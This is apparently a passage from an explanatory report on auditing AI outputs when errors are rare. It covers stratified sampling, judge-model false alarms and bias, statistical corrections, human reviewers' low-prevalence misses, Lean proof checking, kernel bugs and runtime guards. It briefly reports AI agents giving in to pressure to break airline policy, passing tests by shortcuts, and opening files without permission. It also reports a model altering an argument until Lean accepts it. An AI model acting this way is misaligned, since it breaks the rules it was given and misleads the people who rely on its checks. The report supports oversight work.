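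Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used Docent to study 13 agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Judge models then checked the grading against the transcripts, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Many apparently hard cases were therefore bad tests, so if the insurer's tool disagrees with an expert about a landslip claim, the insurer should check the expert's answer too.

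The transcripts also revealed a weakness that was not visible in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar.

Judge models make mistakes of their own, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task. For rare events such as a deleted database, they advise evaluators to focus on not missing any, since people can check the few transcripts that the judge flags. Their argument is persuasive when the action is plain to see in the transcript. However, a judge model that misinterprets the landslip clause will fail to flag an agent's misreading of it.

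A transcript can also suggest a convincing but wrong explanation of a failure. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by building new tasks with the same suspected trigger. If an agent had calculated a total but stopped before saving the report, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the result. Of the 119 explanations, 48 described an error that did not recur in any new task, and only 20 described one that recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with three or more tasks tried. An occasional error could fail to recur by chance, but the result is a good reason not to redesign a system based on one transcript.

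### How recent models score

Rare diseases are still difficult for general-purpose models. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working alone, ranked the correct disease first in 35.1% of 370 cases, while a specialised agent did so in 58.6%. *RareLens* (2026) tested another specialised system on 8,567 cases. Its top five suggestions included the correct disease in 79.6% of cases at the first visit, and in 96.1% once test results were available. Much of the difficulty at the first visit therefore came from missing information, as with the insurer's whiplash claims.

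*KlinikeBench* (2026) tests newer models on demanding clinical tasks but does not select the tasks for rarity. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but met every requirement in only 29.4%, the best result of 31 models. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% and 24.3% on the same measures. Models often failed to complete the required tool use. These models can look nearly ready for use or far from it, depending on how failure is defined.

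Rare cases are also hard to grade automatically. CUPCase is a benchmark of 3,562 published reports of patients with uncommon presentations. *NSIDDx* (2026) reports that only about 700 of these reports have a diagnosis that exactly matches a name in the disease databases it used, so a program that relied on those matches could grade only about a fifth of the cases.

In driving, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best published score on Waymo's benchmark of rare scenes, 8.135 out of 10. The previous best was 8.079, and the best early entry that Xu and colleagues described scored 7.986. People rate three possible paths for each scene, and a model's plan gets the rating of the closest path, with a deduction if it strays too far from it. A path needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible, but no plan can score below 4, however bad it is. If every plan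 scored either 9 or 4, an average of 8.135 would mean that about one in six scored 4. In a separate simulator, where the car had to follow its own plans, Seo and Joa's system completed 262 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision.

### Why found failures do not give a rate

A search algorithm is designed to produce failures, so its success rate depends on the search as well as the system. Lee and colleagues' search found failures from 18% of its starting positions, while a later version of ACAS X failed in about 1 in 5,700 encounters in an ordinary simulation of almost six million. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems. To estimate that probability, Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, propose using the failures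 that a search finds to guide importance sampling.

Failures in artificial cases may not happen in real use. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, but Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the effect of those early warnings, so they concluded that sudden dangerous manoeuvres were even rarer than their model predicted. Artificial tests can also be faulty. Huang and colleagues' system tried 1,451 times to build a test. Automatic checks rejected 349 of the results, and an AI reviewer rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. An insurer that generates landslip claims may get neat, complete ones, while real claims come with blurred photographs and missing dates. To check, it could mix the two and ask experienced staff to tell them apart. If staff can do this easily, the artificial claims are a poor substitute for real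 ones.

### Failure types nobody has found

No search of this kind can prove that it has found every type of failure. When Lee and colleagues' algorithm found no failure from a starting position, they could not tell whether no failure was possible or the algorithm had missed one. Mathematical proof can rule out failures, but usually only for a simplified model of the system. Huang and colleagues sorted 1,244 agent failures into 565 groups, an average of about two per group, and the largest group had only 15. With so many small groups, further searching would probably find new ones.

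The insurer can, however, track how often new types appear. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the probability that the next failure will be of a new type:

probability of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of failures seen.

Suppose auditors find 200 errors in a random sample of decisions on rare claims and sort them into 60 types, 30 of which appear only once. Dividing 30 by 200 gives an estimate that 15% of the tool's errors on rare claims, or about 300 of 2,000 a year, are of types the auditors have not yet seen. If they later have 1,000 errors and only 20 types that appear once, the estimate falls to 2%, or about 40 errors a year.

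The estimate is valid only if the failures are sampled at random while the system and the mix of cases stay the same. Failures found by a search algorithm do not qualify, because the algorithm selects which cases to test. The estimate also depends on what counts as one type of failure. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule that kept dissimilar failures apart, 505 groups in one set of 961 failures merged into 23. So the insurer would have to define a type before it started counting.

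Even a very low estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new type gives little information about how severe that failure could be. A type of failure that happens once in ten years barely affects this probability, but it could do more damage than all the others combined.

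## How can outputs be audited when errors are rare?

An output audit can measure accuracy on rare cases if auditors sample enough of those cases and then correct for the oversampling. With 500 expert grades, the insurer could measure its tool's accuracy on rare claims to within a few percentage points. Serious errors, which occur in 1 in 10,000 claims, are much harder to count. Judge models raise too many false alarms when errors are that rare, and people who seldom see errors tend to miss them.

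### Deciding what counts as an error

Auditors cannot grade a decision until they know what would make it wrong. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so an agent that reaches the right decision by opening a file it had no permission to read has still failed. They also count a right answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. Under this rule, the insurer would record an error whenever its tool refused an invalid landslip claim for the wrong reason. (An external audit of the whole organisation, which also covers its management and procedures, is a separate exercise.)

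A scoring form can hide errors that the grader has noticed if it has no category for them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge model scored each conversation on the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. Reviewers found 30 recurring problems with the agent, and half of them, such as losing track of what was in the customer's cart, fitted none of these categories. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or in the confirmation of an order, and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The software that passed or failed each conversation did not use these notes. It checked only for crashes and breaches of a few fixed rules, and passed all 220 conversations.

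### Drawing the sample

The simplest design is to grade 1,000 of the year's million claims, chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that without random selection, the grades establish little about the claims that weren't graded. If auditors grade 1,000 hand-picked claims and find 22 errors, the total number of errors in the million could be anything from 22 to 999,022.

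A random 1,000 would include only about ten rare claims. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* claims, it is

√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is almost 13 percentage points with ten rare claims and under 2 points with 500. The table compares the random sample with a stratified one. Its last row assumes, as before, that the tool makes a serious error on 1 in 200 rare claims and 1 in 20,000 common ones.

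| | 1,000 random claims | 500 common and 500 rare claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rare claims in the sample | About 10 | 500 |
| Standard error, accuracy on rare claims | 12.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Standard error, overall accuracy | 0.46 points | 0.62 points |
| Serious errors expected in the sample | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Suppose the auditors find 10 errors among the 500 common claims and 100 among the 500 rare ones. The error rate in the sample is 11%, but half the sample is rare claims, which make up only 1% of the real total. Weighting each group by its true share gives the tool's overall error rate:

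0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 2.18%.

The stratified sample measures overall accuracy less precisely because it contains half as many common claims. If the insurer cared only about overall accuracy, it should use Neyman allocation, which gives each group a share of the sample in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here, that would put about 28 rare claims in the sample of 1,000.

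Choi and colleagues tested ways to divide human grades among groups of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, and the groups were very uneven in size. With 200 grades in total, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got an equal share and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal shares were worse than no grouping. The method works even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence is used only to group the answers.

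A sample of 500 rare claims may still be too small to estimate the error rate for one type. If the sample were spread evenly over 50 types, it would include about ten landslip claims, and the standard error for landslip would again be near 13 percentage points. The insurer receives only about 200 landslip claims a year, so it could grade them all.

### From grades to a decision

If experts find that the tool decided 400 of the 500 rare claims correctly, its estimated accuracy on rare claims is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for the insurer to act on if its staff would get 75% of these claims right, which is worse than the tool, or 90%, which is better. If the experts had checked only ten rare claims and found eight correct, the range would be 49% to 94%, too wide for the insurer to know what to do.

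The insurer should set its threshold before it sees the grades. It should also look beyond the sample for more errors of the kinds it finds. Each rare claim in the stratified sample represents 20 in the full year's total, so if 12 of the 100 errors on rare claims came from one misread clause, the year's decisions probably include about 240 such errors. The insurer can search for them and pay the customers affected. After engineers correct the fault, the auditors need a fresh sample, because the corrected tool may do unusually well on the claims that revealed the fault.

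### Why a good judge model raises so many false alarms

Experts would need about 330 hours to grade 1,000 claims at 20 minutes each. A judge model could read all one million claims. Suppose its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 98%, both for errors in general and for serious errors.

| Errors sought | Real errors | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
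| Any error, rare claims only | 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |
| Any error, all claims | 21,800 | 20,710 | 19,564 | 51% |
| Serious errors, all claims | 100 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |

The judge is equally accurate in each row, but the share of its flags that are right falls from 92% to less than 1 in 200. When serious errors are rare, the 2% of decisions without them that the judge wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of errors it catches. Reading the 20,093 flags in the last row would take one expert about four years. The judge is still useful, since a flagged claim is about 47 times as likely as a random one to contain a serious error. But for half of the flags to be right, its specificity would have to be about 99.99%.

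Real checkers have the same problem. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test of an AI checker on 800 consecutive reports from an emergency department, which contained 117 errors. Only 56.5% of its flags were right, even though errors were fairly common. At an error rate like the insurer's 2.2%, only about one in seven of the same checker's flags would be right. Reviewing reports with the AI was still faster than proofreading without it, because a person can dismiss many false alarms quickly, whereas a false alarm about a landslip claim might take 20 minutes.

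A single accuracy figure does not show how much work the alerts create. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical laboratories, recommends reporting the number of alerts per specimen tested, the share that are correct and the hours people spend on them.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the insurer can work backwards from the share of claims it flags to the true error rate. Flags come from real errors and from false alarms, so

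flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The insurer's judge flags 2.0093% of claims for serious errors, so the corrected rate is (0.020093 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

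The correction fails if the insurer is even slightly wrong about the specificity. If the true figure is 98% but the insurer believes it is 98.1%, the same flags produce an estimate of about 1,170 serious errors a year instead of 100. If it believes the figure is 97.9%, the estimate is about minus 980. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to grade about 75,000 correct decisions, more than twice the 30,000 clean tests that would show directly that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The correction is much better suited to common errors. For errors of every kind, a 0.1-point mistake in specificity would move the estimate of 2.18% by only about 0.11 points.

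Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show how to calculate the uncertainty. If the judge reads *n* outputs, and people have graded *m*₁ correct outputs and *m*₂ wrong ones to measure its specificity *Sp* and sensitivity *Se*, then the variance (the square of the standard error) of the corrected rate *r* is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₁ + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₂] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

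where *f* is the flag rate. Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. When errors are rare, *r* is small and the middle term dominates, so most of the human grades should go to correct outputs.

The human grades used to calibrate the judge are often better used to measure the error rate directly. By this formula, the insurer would need about 1,090 grades to calibrate its judge well enough to match a direct audit of 1,000 claims. For serious errors, it would need more than 200 times as many grades as a direct audit. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairs of models, with one model judging the other's answers, and calibration needed fewer human grades in only six. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would take four times as many grades as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 is usually right, so a judge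 can score well by accepting nearly every answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and none beat direct human grading, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

A small calibration set can leave the judge's accuracy uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be from 91% to 99%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their margins of error, but they had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on pairs of human comments, because the calibration set had none.

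That assumption can reverse a comparison between two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, separately for each system. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In such conditions, using one calibration for both models could give a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An insurer that compares a new version of its tool with the old one should therefore calibrate the judge separately on each version.

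If the automatic judge flags nothing, the corrected estimate of the error rate is zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues make this point about a batch of 100 conversations in which the judge found no failures but human review confirmed 23 defects.

### Combining many judge grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the auditors to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the auditors subtract the judge's average mistake on that sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

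estimate = flag rate on all outputs − (flag rate in the sample − error rate people found in the sample).

Suppose the judge flags 4.03% of the million claims. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 45 (4.5%) and experts find 24 errors (2.4%). The estimated error rate is 4.03% − (4.5% − 2.4%) = 1.93%. This is lower than the experts' 2.4% because the sample had a higher share of flagged claims than the full million, so it probably had a higher share of errors too.

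In this example the adjustment is too large, because about half the flags are false alarms. A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a number λ, which the auditors choose to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = 2.4% + λ × (4.03% − 4.5%).

For this judge, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 2.17%. The standard error falls from 0.46 to 0.33 percentage points, an improvement that would otherwise require about 900 more expert grades. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

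Using a judge reduces the number of human grades needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's flags and the human grades. This saving is 48% for errors of every kind but only 0.4% for serious errors, because nearly all the flags for serious errors are false alarms. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if the saving is at least 40% and regards anything below 20% as too poor to use. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades to calculate a result.

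Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations of numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge produces little random variation, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

Another option is to use the judge's grades only where they are likely to be right. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, as the judge, agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers. The paper uses a classifier trained to predict where the two would agree to filter the judge's grades. An insurer might use its judge for windscreen claims and leave landslip claims to experts.

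Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if errors are more or less common in the human-graded sample than in the outputs under audit. Grades from a dry summer could therefore give the insurer a biased error rate for a wet winter. The older correction would still work, but only if the judge were as accurate on landslip claims as on the rest, which is doubtful. Grading a new random sample each season avoids both problems.

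A judge can also help choose which outputs people grade. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give each output a known chance of selection, which is higher when the human grade is harder to predict. Each graded output counts in inverse proportion to its chance, so one with a 1% chance counts as 100. Auditors can look at the results as they go and stop at any time, and the margin of error remains valid. On choices between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human grades to produce an interval 10 points wide, 21% fewer than the best alternative.

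An interval that wide is far too coarse for serious errors, and a single unexpected one can dominate the estimate. If a claim with a 0.1% chance of selection contained a serious error, it would count as 1,000 serious errors. The insurer also can't ignore the claims its judge passes. Even if experts read all 20,093 flagged claims, they would need to check about 29,400 of the remaining claims, and find no serious errors, to show that those remaining claims contain no more than 100. That is almost as many checks as they would need without a judge.

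### What judge models get wrong

All these methods work better when the judge's mistakes depend little on an output's style or origin, but recent tests have found mistakes that depend on both.

Judge models tend to prefer their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. A model's skill at answering cannot explain this difference, because the judges were ranking the same answers. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly. If the insurer's judge and claims tool use the same model, the judge may rate the tool's decisions too highly.

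Style also affects judge models more than it affects people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models chose answers with headings and bullet points 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did, though the comparison used only 30 pairs and two readers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between an answer's length and how wordy judge models rated it, against 0.44 for human raters. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that do and don't reason before writing. A judge model chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs and people chose it in 55.2%, although the same kind of judge had agreed well with people in an earlier setting. Such a judge might approve a neat, lengthy refusal of a valid landslip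 claim.

Adding more judges helps less when the judges make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On the errors Jev made with most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Some of these "errors" may reflect unstated habits of the human raters, since almost all the judges gave lower scores than people did. But an insurer that takes agreement between two judges as proof of a correct decision will miss the errors they share.

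### Do people catch rare errors?

Auditors measure judge models against human grades, and Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that people do much of the checking in practice. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching a series of images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, items in baggage, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people looking for several targets at once also missed the less common ones more often.

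Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the worst published figures, and rarity may not be the only cause of the misses. Targets occur in well under 1% of cases in both cancer screening and baggage checks (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). The insurer's serious errors are rarer still. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each randomly chosen claim would come across a serious error about once every two years.

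People miss rare targets partly because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

All of this evidence comes from searching images, and reading an insurance claim takes more thought, so the size of the effect may differ. If it were similar, the insurer's reviewers would miss about 30% of the 95 serious errors its judge had flagged, and the two stages together would catch about 67 of the 100. Stratified sampling should also help here. A fifth of the tool's decisions on rare claims are wrong, so reviewers who read a batch of those claims would find errors often enough to stay alert.

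Reviewers of AI output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people looked for target letters while a simulated AI model drew boxes around its suggestions. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. People who overestimated a poor model's accuracy also missed more of the targets it had failed to mark. Reviewers may therefore check for the insurer's tool's remaining errors less carefully as the tool improves.

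*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The participants were not medical experts and the medical task was simulated, so professionals who see the same warning every day may respond to it less.

### Ways to miss fewer errors

Managers can plant known errors among the real cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this method reduced misses in a laboratory search. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real one. Eye tracking showed that people had learned to look for the features of the planted targets rather than to search more thoroughly. If an insurer planted only wrong dates, its reviewers would probably get better at catching wrong dates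 but not at catching misreadings of landslip clauses.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 70%, give or take 9 points. If they also find 21 real errors, the true total is probably about 30, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. In the radiology study, researchers added 127 errors to reports for the early tests, and they acknowledge that such errors cannot reproduce the variety found in practice. Omissions were the most common real errors, and they can be hard to notice because nothing on the page is visibly wrong.

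*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can reduce misses too. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven attempted remedies, of which only one worked. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also led people to raise more false alarms. This may still be worthwhile for the insurer, since a missed serious error does far more harm than a false alarm.

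In a blind second review, each reviewer works without seeing the other's findings. This differs from having two people search together, which was one of the remedies that failed. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. The two agreed on 90% of them, but mostly because few conversations had defects. One person flagged 15 and the other 9, and in seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

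The overlap between two blind reviews can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 30 of the second's 50, which suggests that the first catches about 60% of all errors, so there are probably about 40 ÷ 0.6 = 67 in total. Together the reviewers found 60, so they probably missed about seven. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, because both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

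Reviewers can also decide each case before they see the AI's answer. This should prevent automation bias, since there is no suggestion to accept, but it means doing the whole job again, so it suits a sample of 500 rare claims better than a million. Suppose each claim is either approved or refused, a reviewer decides 90% of rare claims correctly and the tool 80%, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the tool's. They will disagree on about 130 of the 500, and a second expert can settle those. The tool will be wrong in about 90 of them and the reviewer in 40, so treating every disagreement as the tool's error would overstate its error rate. In about ten more claims, both will make the same mistake and nobody will notice. Such shared mistakes will be more common if the policy wording is confusing enough to mislead both.

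## Can each output be checked before it is used?

Each output can be checked before it is used if someone can write a checker that accepts only correct outputs. It then hardly matters how reliable the system that produced them is. Such checkers exist for mathematical proofs and for some properties of software. Nobody has one for insurance decisions, but an insurer can still check parts of each decision, stop certain harmful errors and have its tool pass doubtful claims to a person.

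### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one of the best known, a part called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 can still be useful, because its user can discard the proofs that the kernel rejects. The check is as strict for a rare kind of theorem as for a common one, a property that Amit and colleagues call soundness.

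On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena. Lean's proof checker would have rejected any proof that relied on the wrong sign.

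Roughly 400 manuscripts had no code, so their readers have to check the arguments themselves. In about 38 of 290 cases where there is code, it doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said only that the code was formal versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more.

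### Is it the right theorem?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what it should. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

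An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately put one in a formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives zero. Karazoupis used this to write a condition that looks like "the two primes add up to the target" but that 3 and 3 satisfy for every even target from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, whose steps were all valid, although the theorem it proved was not Goldbach's conjecture.

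Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reported in November that its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the hardest ones carefully. Xena argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, because the classification is an exact list, and a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false.

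A formal proof can also cover less than the papers it accompanies. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. Disproving it takes only one counterexample, and Lean accepted the proof of one. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

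A valid formal proof also does not show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. A model that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language in every case. They do not object to the validity of the formal proof. Readers can rely on it to know that the theorem is true, if it states the theorem correctly, but not to justify reusing the written argument.

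An insurer would have the same problem if it rewrote its landslip clause as formal rules. A program could confirm that a refusal follows from the rules and the recorded facts, but not that the rules mean the same as the policy or that the slope moved as the claim form describes.

### Errors in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof even though it was wrong. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A fix for nanoda's bug was already available, but the test had used a week-old version.

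Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post from that week, questioned the value of a second checker. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura had examples, after an AI system specialised in security found more bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught every one. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so they do not show how often a second checker would help in ordinary work.

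*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels, or proof checkers, that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. That proof doesn't rule out a bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. Lean's developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust, whose tools are unlikely to contain the same bug. Having checkers that fail in different ways matters more than how many there are.

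### Checks on part of an output

Software tests check a program on particular inputs. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the Lean programming language, and the result passed the library's tests. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides, reports that the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof covers rare inputs that no test would include. An insurer could ask for a proof that its payment software never pays more than the sum insured, but not for a proof that the tool understands landslips.

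Rule and range checks require fewer resources. A short program can reject a payment above the policy limit, a loss dated before the policy began, or a refusal that cites a clause the policy does not contain. Each check almost always catches one kind of error, but a decision can pass all of them and still be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby build their approach to safety on such checks. They surround an AI component with guards, which are simpler programs that check its behaviour during use and step in when it breaks a safety rule. Engineers can examine and test simple guards in the traditional way, unlike a trained model. The case for the whole system's safety then depends mainly on the guards. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations restrict an AI agent's permissions as if it were an untrusted user account, and enforce the limits with separate software that the agent cannot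 override.

A guard can work without assessing whether a decision is right. Suppose the insurer's guard sends every refusal of a claim for an uninhabitable home to a human reviewer. If there are 2,000 such refusals a year and they include 80 of the 100 serious errors, reviewers will find one serious error in every 25 cases. The judge model in the previous section's example found about one in every 211 flags. At 20 minutes a case, the reviews would take about 670 hours a year.

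The guard also needs reliable facts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can locate it, and a conventional autopilot can bring it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must locate pedestrians, which usually takes AI. Before a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, and never predicted her path correctly. A guard that used the same classifications would have had the same problem. In the insurer's case, the guard is dependable if customers tick a box to say their home is uninhabitable, but less so if the AI tool infers this from photographs.

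Guards also have drawbacks. A car that brakes whenever a simple sensor detects an obstacle will sometimes brake when nothing is there, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that intervening can create new hazards. The insurer has an easier fallback because a claim can usually wait a day for a person to read it.

### Why two checkers can miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or about 55 of the 21,800 errors the insurer's tool makes each year. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and they miss 1,090. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

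share missed by both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of correlation among nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the insurer's two checkers had the same correlation, they would both miss 2.1% of errors, or about 460 a year, more than eight times as many as if they missed errors independently.

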